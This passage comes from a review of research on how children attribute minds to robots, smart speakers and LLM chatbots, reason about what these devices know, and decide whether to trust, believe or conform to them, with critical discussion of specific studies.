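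A tendency to say yes is unlikely to fully explain why younger children rate robots higher. In the Italian study, five-year-olds gave the robots higher scores than older children did, but scored the person about half a point lower. A tendency to say yes would have raised both scores. The five-year-olds were also less willing than older children to say that the robot NAO could be angry, sad or afraid. Flanagan and colleagues provide a further check, because their question could not be answered yes or no. They described a machine doing something harmless that it was programmed to do, such as a Roomba cleaning only the bedroom, and asked whether it "had to" do this or "could choose" to do otherwise. With each additional year of age, the odds of answering "could choose" fell by 37%.

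A more awkward possibility is that younger children don't distinguish well between the things they are asked about. A five-year-old who is tired of the questions might say yes to about three in five of them, whatever the picture shows. That would raise the robot's score and lower the person's, as happened in Italy. Asking about something plainly mindless, such as a spoon, would reveal this, because the spoon would also score about 3. Neither the Italian study nor the one with Fluffo included such an object.

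A child who says yes to everything will agree that the robot gets angry, but a polite child should agree only to flattering statements about it. The Italian five-year-olds answered roughly as polite children would, though the scores fit equally well with Manzi and colleagues' view that the children sincerely saw NAO as a good playmate without bad feelings. To tell politeness from sincerity, a researcher could have some children answer in front of the robot and others answer to an adult unconnected with it after it has left the room. If the children are sincere, both groups should answer the same way.

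Pretence is harder to rule out, because a child who is pretending can answer every question consistently. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a puppet or a character on stage. On this account, a child who says Fluffo is sad is right about the character and makes no claim about the software. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023) reply in *Children's interactions with virtual assistants* that people who have used virtual assistants may come to see social robots as a distinct kind of real social agent.

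It is hard to tell whether children believed that the chatbot Fluffo had thoughts and feelings or were only pretending, because the researchers introduced it as a fictional character who lived in the mountains and asked the children to make up stories with it. Comparing the chatbot with a hand puppet of the same red panda, worked by an adult in full view, would help. If the puppet scored as high as the chatbot, the children would probably be describing the character in both cases. If the chatbot scored higher, something about the machine itself must have convinced them.

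Researchers could also ask a child to act on what she has said. Suppose a girl says Fluffo can hear. The researcher turns off the microphone in front of her, whispers where a sticker is hidden, and asks whether Fluffo could now help somebody find it. A child who was only playing along may drop the claim when finding a sticker depends on it, and one who has a real idea of how Fluffo hears should say no because the microphone is off. Feelings are harder to test this way, since a child may comfort a doll that she knows feels nothing. The best evidence of belief would be that a child gives the same answer when the wording and interviewer change, attributes more to Fluffo than to a puppet, and uses her answer to predict what will happen.

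### Which age trends are consistent

The most consistent finding is that children of about four to six attribute more to robots and voice assistants than children of about seven and over do. It appears in the Italian study and in Girouard-Hallam's work on voice assistants, including *Is the Device Always Right?* (2021), in which four- and five-year-olds gave an unfamiliar assistant more human-like characteristics than seven- and eight-year-olds did. Flanagan and colleagues measured the decline most precisely. On a scale from 0 to 3, scores for mind fell by 0.16 points for each year of age, or more than a point between the ages of four and 11. Scores for experience fell by about 0.2 points a year, and most steeply for NAO.

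Older children also make finer distinctions between robots. The Italian five-year-olds distinguished NAO from Robovie only on perception and knowledge, while the seven- and nine-year-olds distinguished them in every domain except imagination. So as children get older, they can attribute less to machines in general while becoming more sensitive to how human a particular machine looks. Older children were also more willing to attribute anger, sadness and fear to NAO, contrary to the general decline.

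Evidence of age differences after about seven is mixed. The Italian seven- and nine-year-olds did not differ reliably in how much they attributed to robots overall, but scores in Flanagan's study declined across the whole age range. Her team found no reliable age difference when they asked whether each machine was more like a computer or a person. Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) asked school-age children and adults whether Alexa seemed like a real person. They also found no difference between the groups, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one in either direction (*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*).

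Nobody has yet shown that the decline holds for LLMs. Langer and colleagues found no link between age and what children attributed to the SmartBot, and Kim and colleagues found none for Fluffo. Both results are weak evidence, because the SmartBot study had only 37 children and the children who met Fluffo were all within two years of one another in age.

These studies compare younger and older children at a single point in time. Flanagan's 11-year-olds had spent their first years in homes without a smart speaker, while her four-year-olds were born after Alexa went on sale. Some of what looks like an effect of age could be a difference between generations. If so, today's four-year-olds may not be as sceptical at 11 as Flanagan's older children were.

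## How children reason about what an AI knows and believes

Children can agree that a smart speaker remembers things and still be wrong about what it remembers or how it got the information. Researchers study this by asking children to predict what a machine will do after someone gives it a particular piece of information, much as children in the Sally–Anne task predict where Sally will look for her marble.

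### Two people or two speakers called Paisia

*Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on a difference between people and devices. If a man tells a woman his favourite song, a second woman in another room doesn't find out, but if he tells a smart speaker, a second speaker on the same account may have the information immediately.

Participants watched films in which a man called Scotty talks either to two women or to two Google Home speakers. The researchers named both women and both speakers "Paisia", a name unfamiliar enough to suit a person or a device. The two women looked different, and so did the two speakers, though the speakers had the same voice. The script was the same in both versions:

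1. In the office, Scotty tells the first Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". Paisia promises to remember this, and plays the song when he asks for his favourite.
2. In the dining room, Scotty tells the second Paisia that his favourite song is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and this Paisia plays that one.
3. Scotty goes back to the office and asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. The film stops there, and the viewer predicts which song will play.

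Viewers who think that the two Paisias have separate minds should choose "Wheels", because nobody has told the first one about the change. Viewers who think that the two share their information should choose "Spider". (Some participants saw the songs in the opposite order, so that a general liking for one song couldn't affect the result.)

The 57 adults mostly chose "Wheels" for the women and "Spider" for the speakers, both far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The 13 adults with more than one speaker at home did not differ detectably from the rest, but the group was so small that the study could easily have missed an effect of experience.

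The 131 children, aged three to eight, took part by video call, and an experimenter read the questions aloud. They also answered three standard false-belief questions about storybook characters. Among children who saw the two women, those who did well on the storybook questions also tended to choose "Wheels" (r = 0.66), so the song question seems to measure an understanding of false belief. Children who saw the speakers answered much like those who saw the women. By about five, they expected each speaker to keep believing what Scotty had told it.

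Dietz and colleagues conclude that children start by applying their understanding of people to conversational AI. They also saw a hint of change in the oldest children, whose answers about the speakers began to depend on whether they had several speakers at home, but it was too weak to count as a finding.

### Why the similar answers are weak evidence

The experiment did not detect a difference between how children reason about women and about speakers, but there could still be one. Each child answered one question with two options. If half of the children saw the speakers, that was about 11 children of each age, and only four or five of those would have had several speakers at home. Even if many seven-year-olds understood that speakers share information, groups this small might not show it.

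The statistical test made this even harder. The researchers tested for a pattern involving three factors at once, namely whether older children with several speakers at home answered differently about speakers than about people. Detecting such a pattern usually takes far more participants than detecting a difference between two groups. To show that children treat speakers like people, the researchers would have to show that any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance.

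The youngest children may answer correctly about the speakers without understanding that speakers can share data. A three-year-old who doesn't yet understand false belief tends to answer with whatever is true now, so she will say "Spider" because that is now Scotty's favourite song. This is wrong for the women, but for the speakers it is the same answer an adult would give. If children later learn that people have separate beliefs, and only after that learn that speakers can share data, their answers about the speakers should go from right to wrong and back to right. An analysis that tests only for steady change with age could miss this. The children's reasons would help distinguish the two kinds of correct answer, since "they're both Google" shows an understanding of the speakers that "he likes Spider now" doesn't. The researchers did ask for reasons, but the paper reports only the choices.

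In 2023, Dietz and colleagues announced a larger version of the study with older children, which could settle some of these questions. It does not seem to have appeared yet.

### The right answer depends on the system

Because the script was the same for women and speakers, Scotty never mentioned whether the speakers were connected. The adults apparently assumed that they were. A child who chose "Wheels" may have thought of the speakers as two people, but she may also have thought of them as two separate machines. "Wheels" would be correct if the speakers were on different accounts. A better test would tell some children that the speakers are connected and others that they aren't. A child who lacked only that fact should change her answer when she learns it.

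With LLMs, the right answer is harder to work out. An LLM does not normally learn from a conversation while it is having one. Each time it composes a reply, the software supplies it with the text of the chat so far, and a new chat starts without that text. Some products add a memory feature, which saves notes about the user and supplies them in later chats. Suppose that a girl mentions her dog's name and later asks what it is:

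| Where she mentions the name | Where she asks about it | Will the system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| To a smart speaker | To another speaker on the same account | Usually, if the assistant saved it |
| To a smart speaker | To a friend's speaker on another account | No |
| In a chat with an LLM | Later in the same chat | Yes, unless the chat has become too long |
| In a chat with an LLM | In a new chat without memory | No |
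| In a chat with an LLM | In a new chat with memory | Perhaps, if the system saved it |
| To a toy that uses an LLM | To another company's toy that uses the same LLM | No |

The girl can't tell these answers from the voice or the name, because a chatbot sounds the same whether or not it has her notes. It can also "remember" conversations that never took place. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave some LLM assistants a memory by supplying five facts about a user and stating, falsely, that they came from earlier sessions. The assistants could then use the facts as if those sessions had happened.

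A child who reasons about AI systems as she would about people can make two opposite mistakes. She may think that a secret she tells the smart speaker in her bedroom stays in that speaker, or she may expect a chatbot to remember her the next day and find that it doesn't.

### Robots with false beliefs

A robot that leaves the room and comes back seems more like Sally, the character in the classic false-belief task, than a smart speaker does. In *Theory of Robot Mind*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) gave Chinese children two false-belief tasks with a NAO robot called Naonao. In one task, Naonao chatted with the child for three minutes, put a ball in a box, said it would come back for the ball, and left. The child then moved the ball to a bag and predicted where Naonao would look first. In the other task, the child watched an experimenter replace the sweets in a box with crayons, then predicted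 what Naonao, which had never seen the box, would say was inside.

Of 20 typically developing children aged five to seven, 11 passed both tasks, seven passed one and two failed both. Twenty autistic children aged five to eight, with similar IQs, found the tasks harder. Four passed both and nine failed both. Every child answered the control questions correctly, so they had all followed what happened.

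Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that most typically developing children attribute false beliefs to a robot. However, a child could also pass by treating Naonao as a device with an outdated record, like a satnav that directs a car down a closed road. The autistic children's results count somewhat against this explanation. In 1992 Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss found that autistic children who failed false-belief tasks usually did well on similar questions about an outdated photograph. If the autistic children in Zhang's study had treated Naonao as a device with an outdated record, more of them should have passed. Instead they did poorly, as autistic children typically do when the question is about a person. The evidence is indirect because the study had no version with a person, and the groups were small.

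The children also chose which of four pictures Naonao most resembled. Among the typically developing children, eight chose the toy, eight the machine, two the human and two the animal. Their choices did not reliably predict how they did on the false-belief tasks. A child can apparently group a robot with machines and still predict what it will do from what it has seen.

*Children's attribution of mental states to humans and social robots* (Goldman, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared how children reason about robots and people using the Theory of Mind Scale, a series of short scenarios that get harder. An early scenario tests whether children understand that two people can want different things, and later ones test their understanding of false beliefs and hidden feelings. Five-year-olds attributed mental states to small figures of humanoid robots much as they did to humans. But the same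 children did not anthropomorphise robots when asked which properties robots have.

These two results are compatible. In the scenarios, as with the doll Sally, a child only has to follow a story, but a child asked by an adult what robots are really like has no story to rely on. Goldman and colleagues conclude that preschoolers extend their reasoning about minds to humanoid robots, particularly in child-friendly scenarios, though the scenarios may explain more of the result than the robots do.

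Children seem to do less of this reasoning when there is no story. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), 58 Italian three- to five-year-olds watched ten-second films in which a woman or the robot Robovie looked at one of two objects, and then said which object the woman or the robot liked. Each child saw three films of the woman and three of the robot, so a child who guessed would pick the object that had been looked at 1.5 times out of three on average. The children picked it 1.95 times for the woman and 1.53 times for the robot, so they hardly used the robot's gaze.

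This is a little surprising, because in the earlier Italian questionnaire study, robots scored highest for intentions and desires. Perhaps children readily agree that a robot wants things but have little idea how to tell what it wants. Robovie's eyes and head always point in the same direction, so some children may not have thought it was looking at anything. The films also contained no speech or interaction, so the result may not apply to a robot that reaches for an object or asks for it.

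Children also seem to accept that a robot can be ignorant. In *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* (Baratgin et al., 2020), a NAO robot playing a pupil who needed the child's help asked the false-belief question. Three-year-olds did better with the robot than with a human questioner. When an adult who obviously knows the answer asks where somebody will look, a small child may suspect that the adult is asking about something else. With a robot that seems not to know, she can take the question at face value. If this explanation is right, some three-year-olds who fail the standard task misunderstand the adult's question rather than the belief, and three-year-olds can see the robot as something that lacks information and wants it.

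### Whether better theory of mind means more mind in machines

Children who are good at reasoning about people might be more likely to see minds in machines, or less likely. *Development and Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, a doctoral dissertation (Tahiroglu, 2012), describes anthropomorphism as theory of mind applied beyond its proper limits. If this is right, children with stronger theory of mind might anthropomorphise machines more. But understanding minds well could also include recognising when something doesn't have one.

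The age trends seem to favour the second possibility, because theory of mind improves over the same years that children attribute less and less to robots and voice assistants. But children of these ages also learn about electricity, computers and biology, any of which could explain the decline. Researchers need to compare children of the same age who differ in theory of mind, and the few studies that come close to doing this have conflicting results.

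Two sources suggest that children with better theory of mind attribute more mental states. According to Baratgin and colleagues, Cinzia Di Dio's group in Milan found that three-year-olds who already understood false belief tended to describe a robot's emotions as mental states. *People, Robots, and Dolls* (Garmon, Sweezy and Severson, 2026), a conference poster, reports in its title that children with better false-belief understanding attributed more mental states "when motivated to share true beliefs". The poster's abstract gives no sample size or figures, so it adds little evidence for now.

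Other researchers found no link. In the experiment with Robovie's gaze, the 21 of 58 children who passed a false-belief task were no better or worse than the rest at inferring what the woman or the robot liked. Children who attributed more neutral and positive mental states to the woman tended to be better at inferring what she liked (r = 0.36), but there was no such link for the robot. Goldman and colleagues asked parents to rate their children's theory of mind. The ratings did not predict four-year-olds' scores on either task, but they predicted how well five-year-olds reasoned about humans on the scale. A single pass-or-fail task and a parent's rating are both crude measures, so both teams could have missed a modest link.

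Research on autism has not settled whether anthropomorphism depends on theory of mind. If it depended on being good at theory of mind, autistic people should anthropomorphize less. But Severson and Woodard (2018), in *Imagining Others’ Minds*, discuss a survey in which 56% of autistic adults said they personify objects. The researchers who ran the survey suggested that anthropomorphism might even result from difficulty in understanding minds. Severson and Woodard point out that the survey can't show this because it did not measure how well the participants understood emotions or other mental states. A later review, *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* (2024), found that researchers still disagree about whether anthropomorphism is an extension of theory of mind.

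In *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, Airenti (2018) argues that people anthropomorphise a thing when they treat it as a partner in an interaction, whatever they think it is. On her account, anthropomorphism is not a belief about the thing. This would explain why the same adult can plead with a car that won't start and an hour later discuss its battery.

Airenti's account would also explain a result from Milan. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (*Shall I Trust You?*, 2020) had 94 Italian children aged three to nine play a guessing game with a person or a NAO robot. The children attributed much less of a mind to the robot but behaved in much the same way towards both partners. If Airenti is right, theory-of-mind scores may reveal little about how a child treats a robot, though they could still help to explain what the child says about it when an adult asks.

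### Theories of artificial minds

Karen Spektor-Precel and David Mioduser proposed one of several theories of artificial minds, based on watching children in a robotics learning environment. As Bharadwaj and Dubé summarise it, children's ideas about an artificial mind lie on a continuum from understanding the robot entirely through their idea of a human mind to having an entirely technological model of it. A child's position on the continuum depends partly on how the robot works and what its programming involves.

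In the case of the two Paisias, this theory predicts that a child at the human end will choose "Wheels", while a child at the technological end will want to know whether the speakers are connected. It also predicts that the same child might answer differently about two kinds of machine, and that learning how one of them works will change her answer about it. The theory is less able to explain a child who is at both ends at once. She might explain in purely technical terms how a speaker stores a song and still think the speaker would be upset if she didn't like the song. Since children often judge thinking and feeling separately, a single continuum is probably too simple.

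Nandini Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed a different theory in 2023. Its descriptive part is that people tend to anthropomorphise social technology and interact with it naturally. This predicts that both children and adults will talk to Paisia as if to a person, even adults who know that the speakers share data, but it doesn't predict which song a child will choose. The prescriptive part is that there is a lot to gain if people and AI systems can each work out the other's internal states. This is mainly a goal for designers, although researchers could test whether conversations go better when both sides understand each other accurately.

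Dietz and colleagues make a more specific claim about development: children start with their theory of people and revise it through experience and teaching. If so, children with connected speakers at home should be the first to choose "Spider", as the oldest children in the study perhaps began to do. That result would also fit Spektor-Precel and Mioduser's view, so it wouldn't distinguish between the two. To do that, researchers could look for children who begin with a technical idea of a machine and only later start treating it like a person, for example after a chatty LLM replaces a scripted speaker at home. Spektor-Precel and Mioduser's continuum allows movement in both directions, while Dietz and colleagues expect children to start from people.

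None of these theories yet specifies which abilities a child needs, and Bharadwaj and Dubé call for researchers to identify them and find ways to measure them. The case of the dog's name suggests that they may include being able to say how a system got a piece of information, whether it will still have it tomorrow, and which other devices or people can access it.

### When the machine also models the child

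A conversational agent may also form a picture of the child and adjust its replies to fit. Researchers call this two-way process mutual theory of mind, in which each side interprets the other and revises its interpretation based on the other's responses. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that its story is "too dark". The chatbot responds as if she were frightened and adds a friendly owl. She replies that she meant the picture on her tablet, and the chatbot suggests turning up the brightness. It now has a better model of her problem, and she has learned that it can't see her screen.

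Yan and colleagues have tried to measure this process message by message. They label whether a user treats the assistant as having a mind, as in "What do you think?", and whether the assistant presents itself as having one. They also label whether each side attributes mental states to the user. An assistant that says "It sounds like you have a great plan already" makes a claim about the user's mind that could be wrong.

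They applied these labels to thousands of conversations in which one LLM played the user and another the assistant. When they described the user as anxious about relationships, the share of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind rose by 13 percentage points. Telling the assistant to be supportive or flattering barely changed this share, and giving it a memory raised the share only when certain LLMs played the user. Because no children or other real people took part, and the results depended heavily on which LLM played the user, they are best treated as hypotheses to test with people. For example, a study could test whether a child attributes more of a mind to a toy that recalls yesterday's conversation.

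How well this works depends on how accurately the system models the child. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) conclude in their review of LLM research, *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, that GPT-4 passes many theory-of-mind tasks and that current models perform much like people, although the processes behind their answers differ. GPT-4 is now an old model, but even a perfect score on stories about characters like Sally would not show that an LLM can understand a real five-year-old, who may mispronounce words, change the subject or say "yes" without having understood. LLMs also tend to be better at working out what someone believes now than at recalling what she believed before learning something new. A tutor needs to do both, because a child's earlier mistake often explains her next one.

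Neither the review nor the simulations tested how well an LLM can infer a child's age, knowledge or feelings. Researchers could test this with recordings of children whose ages and test results they know. The LLM would estimate each child's age, predict which questions she could answer, and judge whether she was bored, upset or confused. Teachers could do the same for comparison. Measuring how often the LLM is confident but wrong would be especially useful, since a young child may not notice that it has misunderstood her or know how to correct it.

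## When children believe an AI and do what it says

A child who has some idea of what information a machine has still needs to decide whether to believe its answers. Believing them is often sensible. A six-year-old who asks a smart speaker how far away the moon is will probably get a better answer than her brother could give. But she makes a mistake if she believes the speaker just as readily about something it has no information about.

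*Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026), which is about users in general rather than children, defines trust in a chatbot as a willingness to accept what it says and act on it without checking. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate the answers are and how easily the user could verify them. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy or purpose warrants, and the opposite mistake is to ignore a system that is right. Finding that most children believed a robot therefore doesn't show overtrust unless the study also shows that they kept believing it when they had reason not to.

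### The selective-trust procedure

Psychologists study this with a procedure that they first used with human informants. It measures selective trust, meaning which of several informants a child chooses to ask or believe:

1. Two informants name objects that the child already knows, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One is always right and the other is always wrong.
2. The researcher shows the child an object she has never seen and asks which informant she would like to ask about it.
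3. Each informant gives the object a different made-up name, such as "gobi" or "danu", and the child says which name she thinks is right.

The child can check the names of the familiar objects, so she can keep track of how accurate each informant has been. She can't check the name of the new object, so she has to rely mainly on that record. If she ignores it, she should pick each informant about half the time. The procedure measures which informant she trusts more, but not how much she trusts either, because a child who believes neither still has to choose one.

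Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman used the procedure with robots in a 2020 paper. According to *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020), 60 three-year-olds watched films of two NAO robots, one purple and one orange, answering a woman. The children preferred to learn from the robot that had been accurate, and those who thought the robots could think and decide for themselves were more likely to do so.

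In a second experiment, 47 other three-year-olds saw two faceless blobs, which the researchers called "machines". A hand pulled a string to make each blob speak in the same voice as the robots. The children could tell which machine had been right, but they did not consistently believe it about the new objects. In an earlier conference summary of the work, *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, Brink and Wellman (2018) attributed the difference to psychological agency, the ability to think and choose.

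That may be right, but the blobs also had no faces, did not respond to the woman and needed somebody to pull a string. A three-year-old who has owned a doll with a pull-string knows that such toys play recordings. She might reasonably conclude that she can't use the blob's correct answers about hairbrushes to predict what it will say next.

Older preschoolers seem more willing to trust robots that are not human-like. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) tested robots that communicated without words and showed little sign of agency. Five-year-olds still trusted the accurate robots more. So if children need an informant to be human-like, this may be true mainly of three-year-olds.

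### A competent robot against an incompetent person

Brink and Wellman had children choose between two robots or two machines, so the children never had to weigh accuracy against being human. *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann and colleagues, 2023) tested that choice. Canadian three- and five-year-olds met a NAO robot that named familiar objects correctly and a person who named them wrongly. Both then named unfamiliar objects. The three-year-olds accepted the robot's names and the person's equally often, while the five-year-olds learned more from the robot. According to Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, the results were similar with a truck-shaped robot, so the five-year-olds did not need the robot to look human. The New Daily's headline, *Little kids trust know-all robots more than incompetent humans* (2023), is therefore true only of the five-year-olds.

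The three-year-olds may not have used the record at all, or they may have noticed that the robot was better but felt drawn to the person, so that the two tendencies cancelled out. The second explanation seems more likely. In the study of gestures, three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to back a competent robot over an incompetent human. Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin also reported in 2023 that younger preschoolers trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot, while older ones did not.

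However, not every study finds that the youngest children prefer people. In a 2024 experiment by Rebecca Stower and colleagues, reported by PsyPost, children aged three to six chose the robot more often than the human when both were reliable. Younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older children increasingly preferred the human, especially when the human was reliable. Perhaps the robot was more exciting. Researchers can't yet say which informant a young child will favour before she knows anything about either. There is much stronger evidence that five-year-olds consider a robot's track record when deciding whether to believe it.

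### Which questions children take to a machine

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) tested whether children understand that an informant who is reliable on one subject may not be reliable on another. Forty children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight heard an unfamiliar voice assistant and a person answer several kinds of question. With age, children trusted the assistant more for facts and the person more for personal information about the experimenter. Girouard summarised the work as showing that the younger group trusted the assistant for personal information about the researcher, and the older group trusted it about science and culture.

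The younger children's answers look like clear overtrust, because a device just out of its box has no obvious way to get a stranger's personal details. The right answer depends on the system here too, since a chatbot with a memory feature may well have stored personal information about its owner. The four-year-olds seem to lack the habit of asking how a device could have got such information.

In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) review studies in which children preferred technology as a source on history, machines and some areas of science, but not on biology, psychology, or personal, emotional or moral matters. They suggest that this is because of the kind of mind children think the technology has.

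To test the idea, they told American six- to nine-year-olds what different robots could do. The children saw pictures of NAO robots that were identical except for colour. Three of the robots each had one of the clusters of capacities that Weisman and colleagues found. The "Mind" robot could work things out and make choices, the "Heart" robot could feel love and tell nice from mean, and the "Body" robot could feel hungry or sick. A fourth robot could do none of these things. In the most careful of the three experiments, the researchers also said what each robot could not do, and checked that the children had understood. These are the average ratings from 96 children, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"):

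| Robot | How smart it is | How nice it is | Wanting to learn from it | Wanting to be friends with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Body | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| None of these | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

The children rated the Heart robot as the nicest but most wanted to learn from the Mind robot. This sensible distinction became clearer with age. Children aged seven and over reliably rated the Mind robot as smarter than the Heart robot, but six-year-olds did not.

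In another experiment, 48 children heard two robots give different names for a new object. Children aged about seven and a half and older believed the Mind robot over the Heart robot more often than chance, while younger children showed no preference. Another 48 children imagined giving stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's donation to copy. They showed no preference at any age. This result is hard to interpret because nobody told the children how much each robot had given, so they had little basis for choosing.

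Neither robot in the naming task had shown that it knew anything. The older children believed the Mind robot because an adult had said it could think, and they might also believe a toy described that way on its box. The experimenter also kept using the name "the Mind robot" while asking the questions, so some children may just have matched the word "mind" to a task about knowledge.

### How trust survives mistakes

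Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, studied how children respond when an accurate partner starts giving wrong answers. They had 168 children aged four to seven play a word-guessing game by video call with either a filmed woman or a filmed NAO robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the child chose a name, and a bell or buzzer indicated whether that choice was right. A child who ignored the partner would agree with it about a third of the time.

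In the first round, before they knew anything about their partner, 61% of children followed the woman and 62% followed the robot. The partner was right for four rounds and then wrong for the next four. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of children still followed their partner, depending on the group. After two mistakes, most had stopped. This is reasonable when a partner has a good record, since a single mistake could be bad luck. Children aged six and seven trusted their partner less than younger children did throughout the game, even while the partner was right.

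The partners also reacted to their mistakes in different ways. Some said "oops I made a mistake", some added "I am so sorry", and some pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". Children gave up fastest on the partners that claimed to have misled them on purpose. Among the older children, an apology worked better for the robot than for the woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that these children thought the woman was just being polite, but took the robot's apology as sincere because they did not expect a machine to apologise. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis with 28 children in each group, so it needs repeating.

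This result is slightly worrying, if it holds up. The apology was no evidence that the robot would be right next time, and the robot kept being wrong. Chatbots built on LLMs readily apologise when a user corrects them, and often make a similar mistake later. A child who takes the apology as a promise to do better would trust such a chatbot too much.

The same study casts some doubt on the importance of agency. Children who thought the robot could think or tell good from bad trusted it no more than others did, contrary to Brink and Wellman's finding with three-year-olds. Children who believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions did trust it more.

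Di Dio and colleagues used their guessing game, played with a person or a robot, to study whether children regain trust in a partner after it has been wrong. An adult hid a doll under one of two boxes. The partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The partner guessed right until the child had copied it three times in a row, then wrong until the child had chosen the other box three times in a row, and then right again. No phase lasted more than ten rounds. The researchers scored the child's willingness to trust the partner from 0 to 8 in each of the three phases.

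Children trusted their partner less in the last phase than in the first, by 1.19 points on average, and trust did not differ reliably between the robot and the person. Three-year-olds were the most trusting and scored 2.64 points higher than nine-year-olds. After adjusting for theory of mind, the researchers also reported that three-year-olds trusted the person more and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. But the estimate for three-year-olds was only about 1.5 times its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), which is too imprecise to rely on.

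The partner couldn't see where the doll was either, so the game doesn't measure belief in an expert. As far as the child knew, the partner's run of correct guesses was luck. Children with better theory of mind copied it less, and Di Dio and colleagues think this is because these children realised the partner didn't know where the doll was. This is plausible, but older children are better at theory of mind anyway, and the link seldom held among children of the same age. It is also hard to interpret a child's choice of the other box, because with two boxes, a partner that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. The child may be using the partner's guesses to find the doll.

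### Giving the wrong answer along with the robots

In all these experiments, the children didn't know the answer and needed to be told it. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether children would follow robots even when they could see that the robots were wrong. It was based on an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951, in which people in a group say aloud which of three lines is as long as a reference line. All but one of them are working for the experimenter, and on certain rounds they all give the same plainly wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group in about a third of those rounds.

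Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three small humanoid robots. At a school in Plymouth, England, 22 children aged seven to nine judged the lines after hearing the robots' answers, and 21 others judged them alone. The robots gave the wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. In those rounds, children with the robots made more mistakes than children alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots', compared with about half if they had chosen wrong lines at random. When the robots were right, the children with them did no worse than the others, so the robots had not simply distracted them. Adults in the same experiment gave in to a group of people but not to the robots.

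The study shows that robots can influence what children say, but not whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. It had no group in which children heard other children give wrong answers, because it is hard to get children to act the part. The children may also have assumed that the robots were better than them at measuring lines. And they answered aloud, in front of the robots. Asch found that people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. If the children had still agreed with the robots when answering privately, that would be better evidence that they believed them.

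The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots and asked for their opinions, not to the robots. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that robots usually belong to a person or organisation that could exert pressure through them. This seems right, and it applies at least as well to a toy or chatbot that a company controls.

### When a doll says it's OK

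*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) looked at judgments of right and wrong instead of line lengths. The study used My Friend Cayla, a commercial doll with the voice of a very young girl, and a hidden operator chose what it said. Of the 40 children, aged four to ten, 12 had the doll as a partner, 14 had an adult and 14 had nobody.

The children first judged whether five things were OK or not OK. Two were moral matters, teasing and hitting another child. The other three concerned social rules, such as taking out a toy at snack time. After a game of tic-tac-toe with their partner, the children answered again, and this time the partner said that all five were OK. The researchers counted how often a child changed from "not OK" to "OK". Children can change their minds for no particular reason, and the group without a partner shows how often that happens.

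Compared with that group, children with the adult changed more answers about social rules, but not reliably more about moral matters. Children with the doll changed more answers about moral matters (p = 0.033), but not reliably more about social rules (p = 0.142). Williams and colleagues conclude that the doll could influence moral judgements but not judgements about social rules.

Twelve children are too few to establish that. The moral result rests on two questions and was one of several tests, and the study could easily have missed an effect on social rules because the sample was so small. Children with the doll changed their moral and social-rule answers about equally often. Some may also have been experimenting. When Cayla approved of teasing, one child stared at it and answered "not OK", but began agreeing with it from the next question on, perhaps to see what would happen.

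The researchers then tested whether the doll could get children to disobey. They gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look in it, and left the room for five minutes. Each child waited with the adult, with the doll or alone. Once a minute, the adult or doll encouraged the child to peek, starting with "There is a surprise in the box!" Eight children opened the box, including six of the 12 with the adult. On average, children waited 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult, 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll and 4 minutes 53 seconds alone. One boy moved the box out of the doll's reach, although the doll couldn't move, and told the doll it was "being very naughty".

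Many of the children treated Cayla as a younger child who needed to learn the rules, so it may have had little influence because it sounded like a toddler rather than because it was a machine. Williams and colleagues expect that a machine that sounded like an adult, or that the child had known longer, would have more effect. Cayla also repeated set lines, whereas an LLM could respond to the child's objections. The adult presumably did this, and almost half of the children with the adult eventually admitted that they wanted to open the box. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a modern toy would have as little influence as Cayla did.

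Surveys that ask children whether they trust a chatbot may be a poor guide to whether they would do what it suggests. One boy scolded the doll Cayla and rejected every one of its answers, then told the researchers that it always told the truth because "She is a very nice doll". Across the group, children's ratings of the doll's truthfulness did not predict which of them had gone along with it.

### What children tell machines

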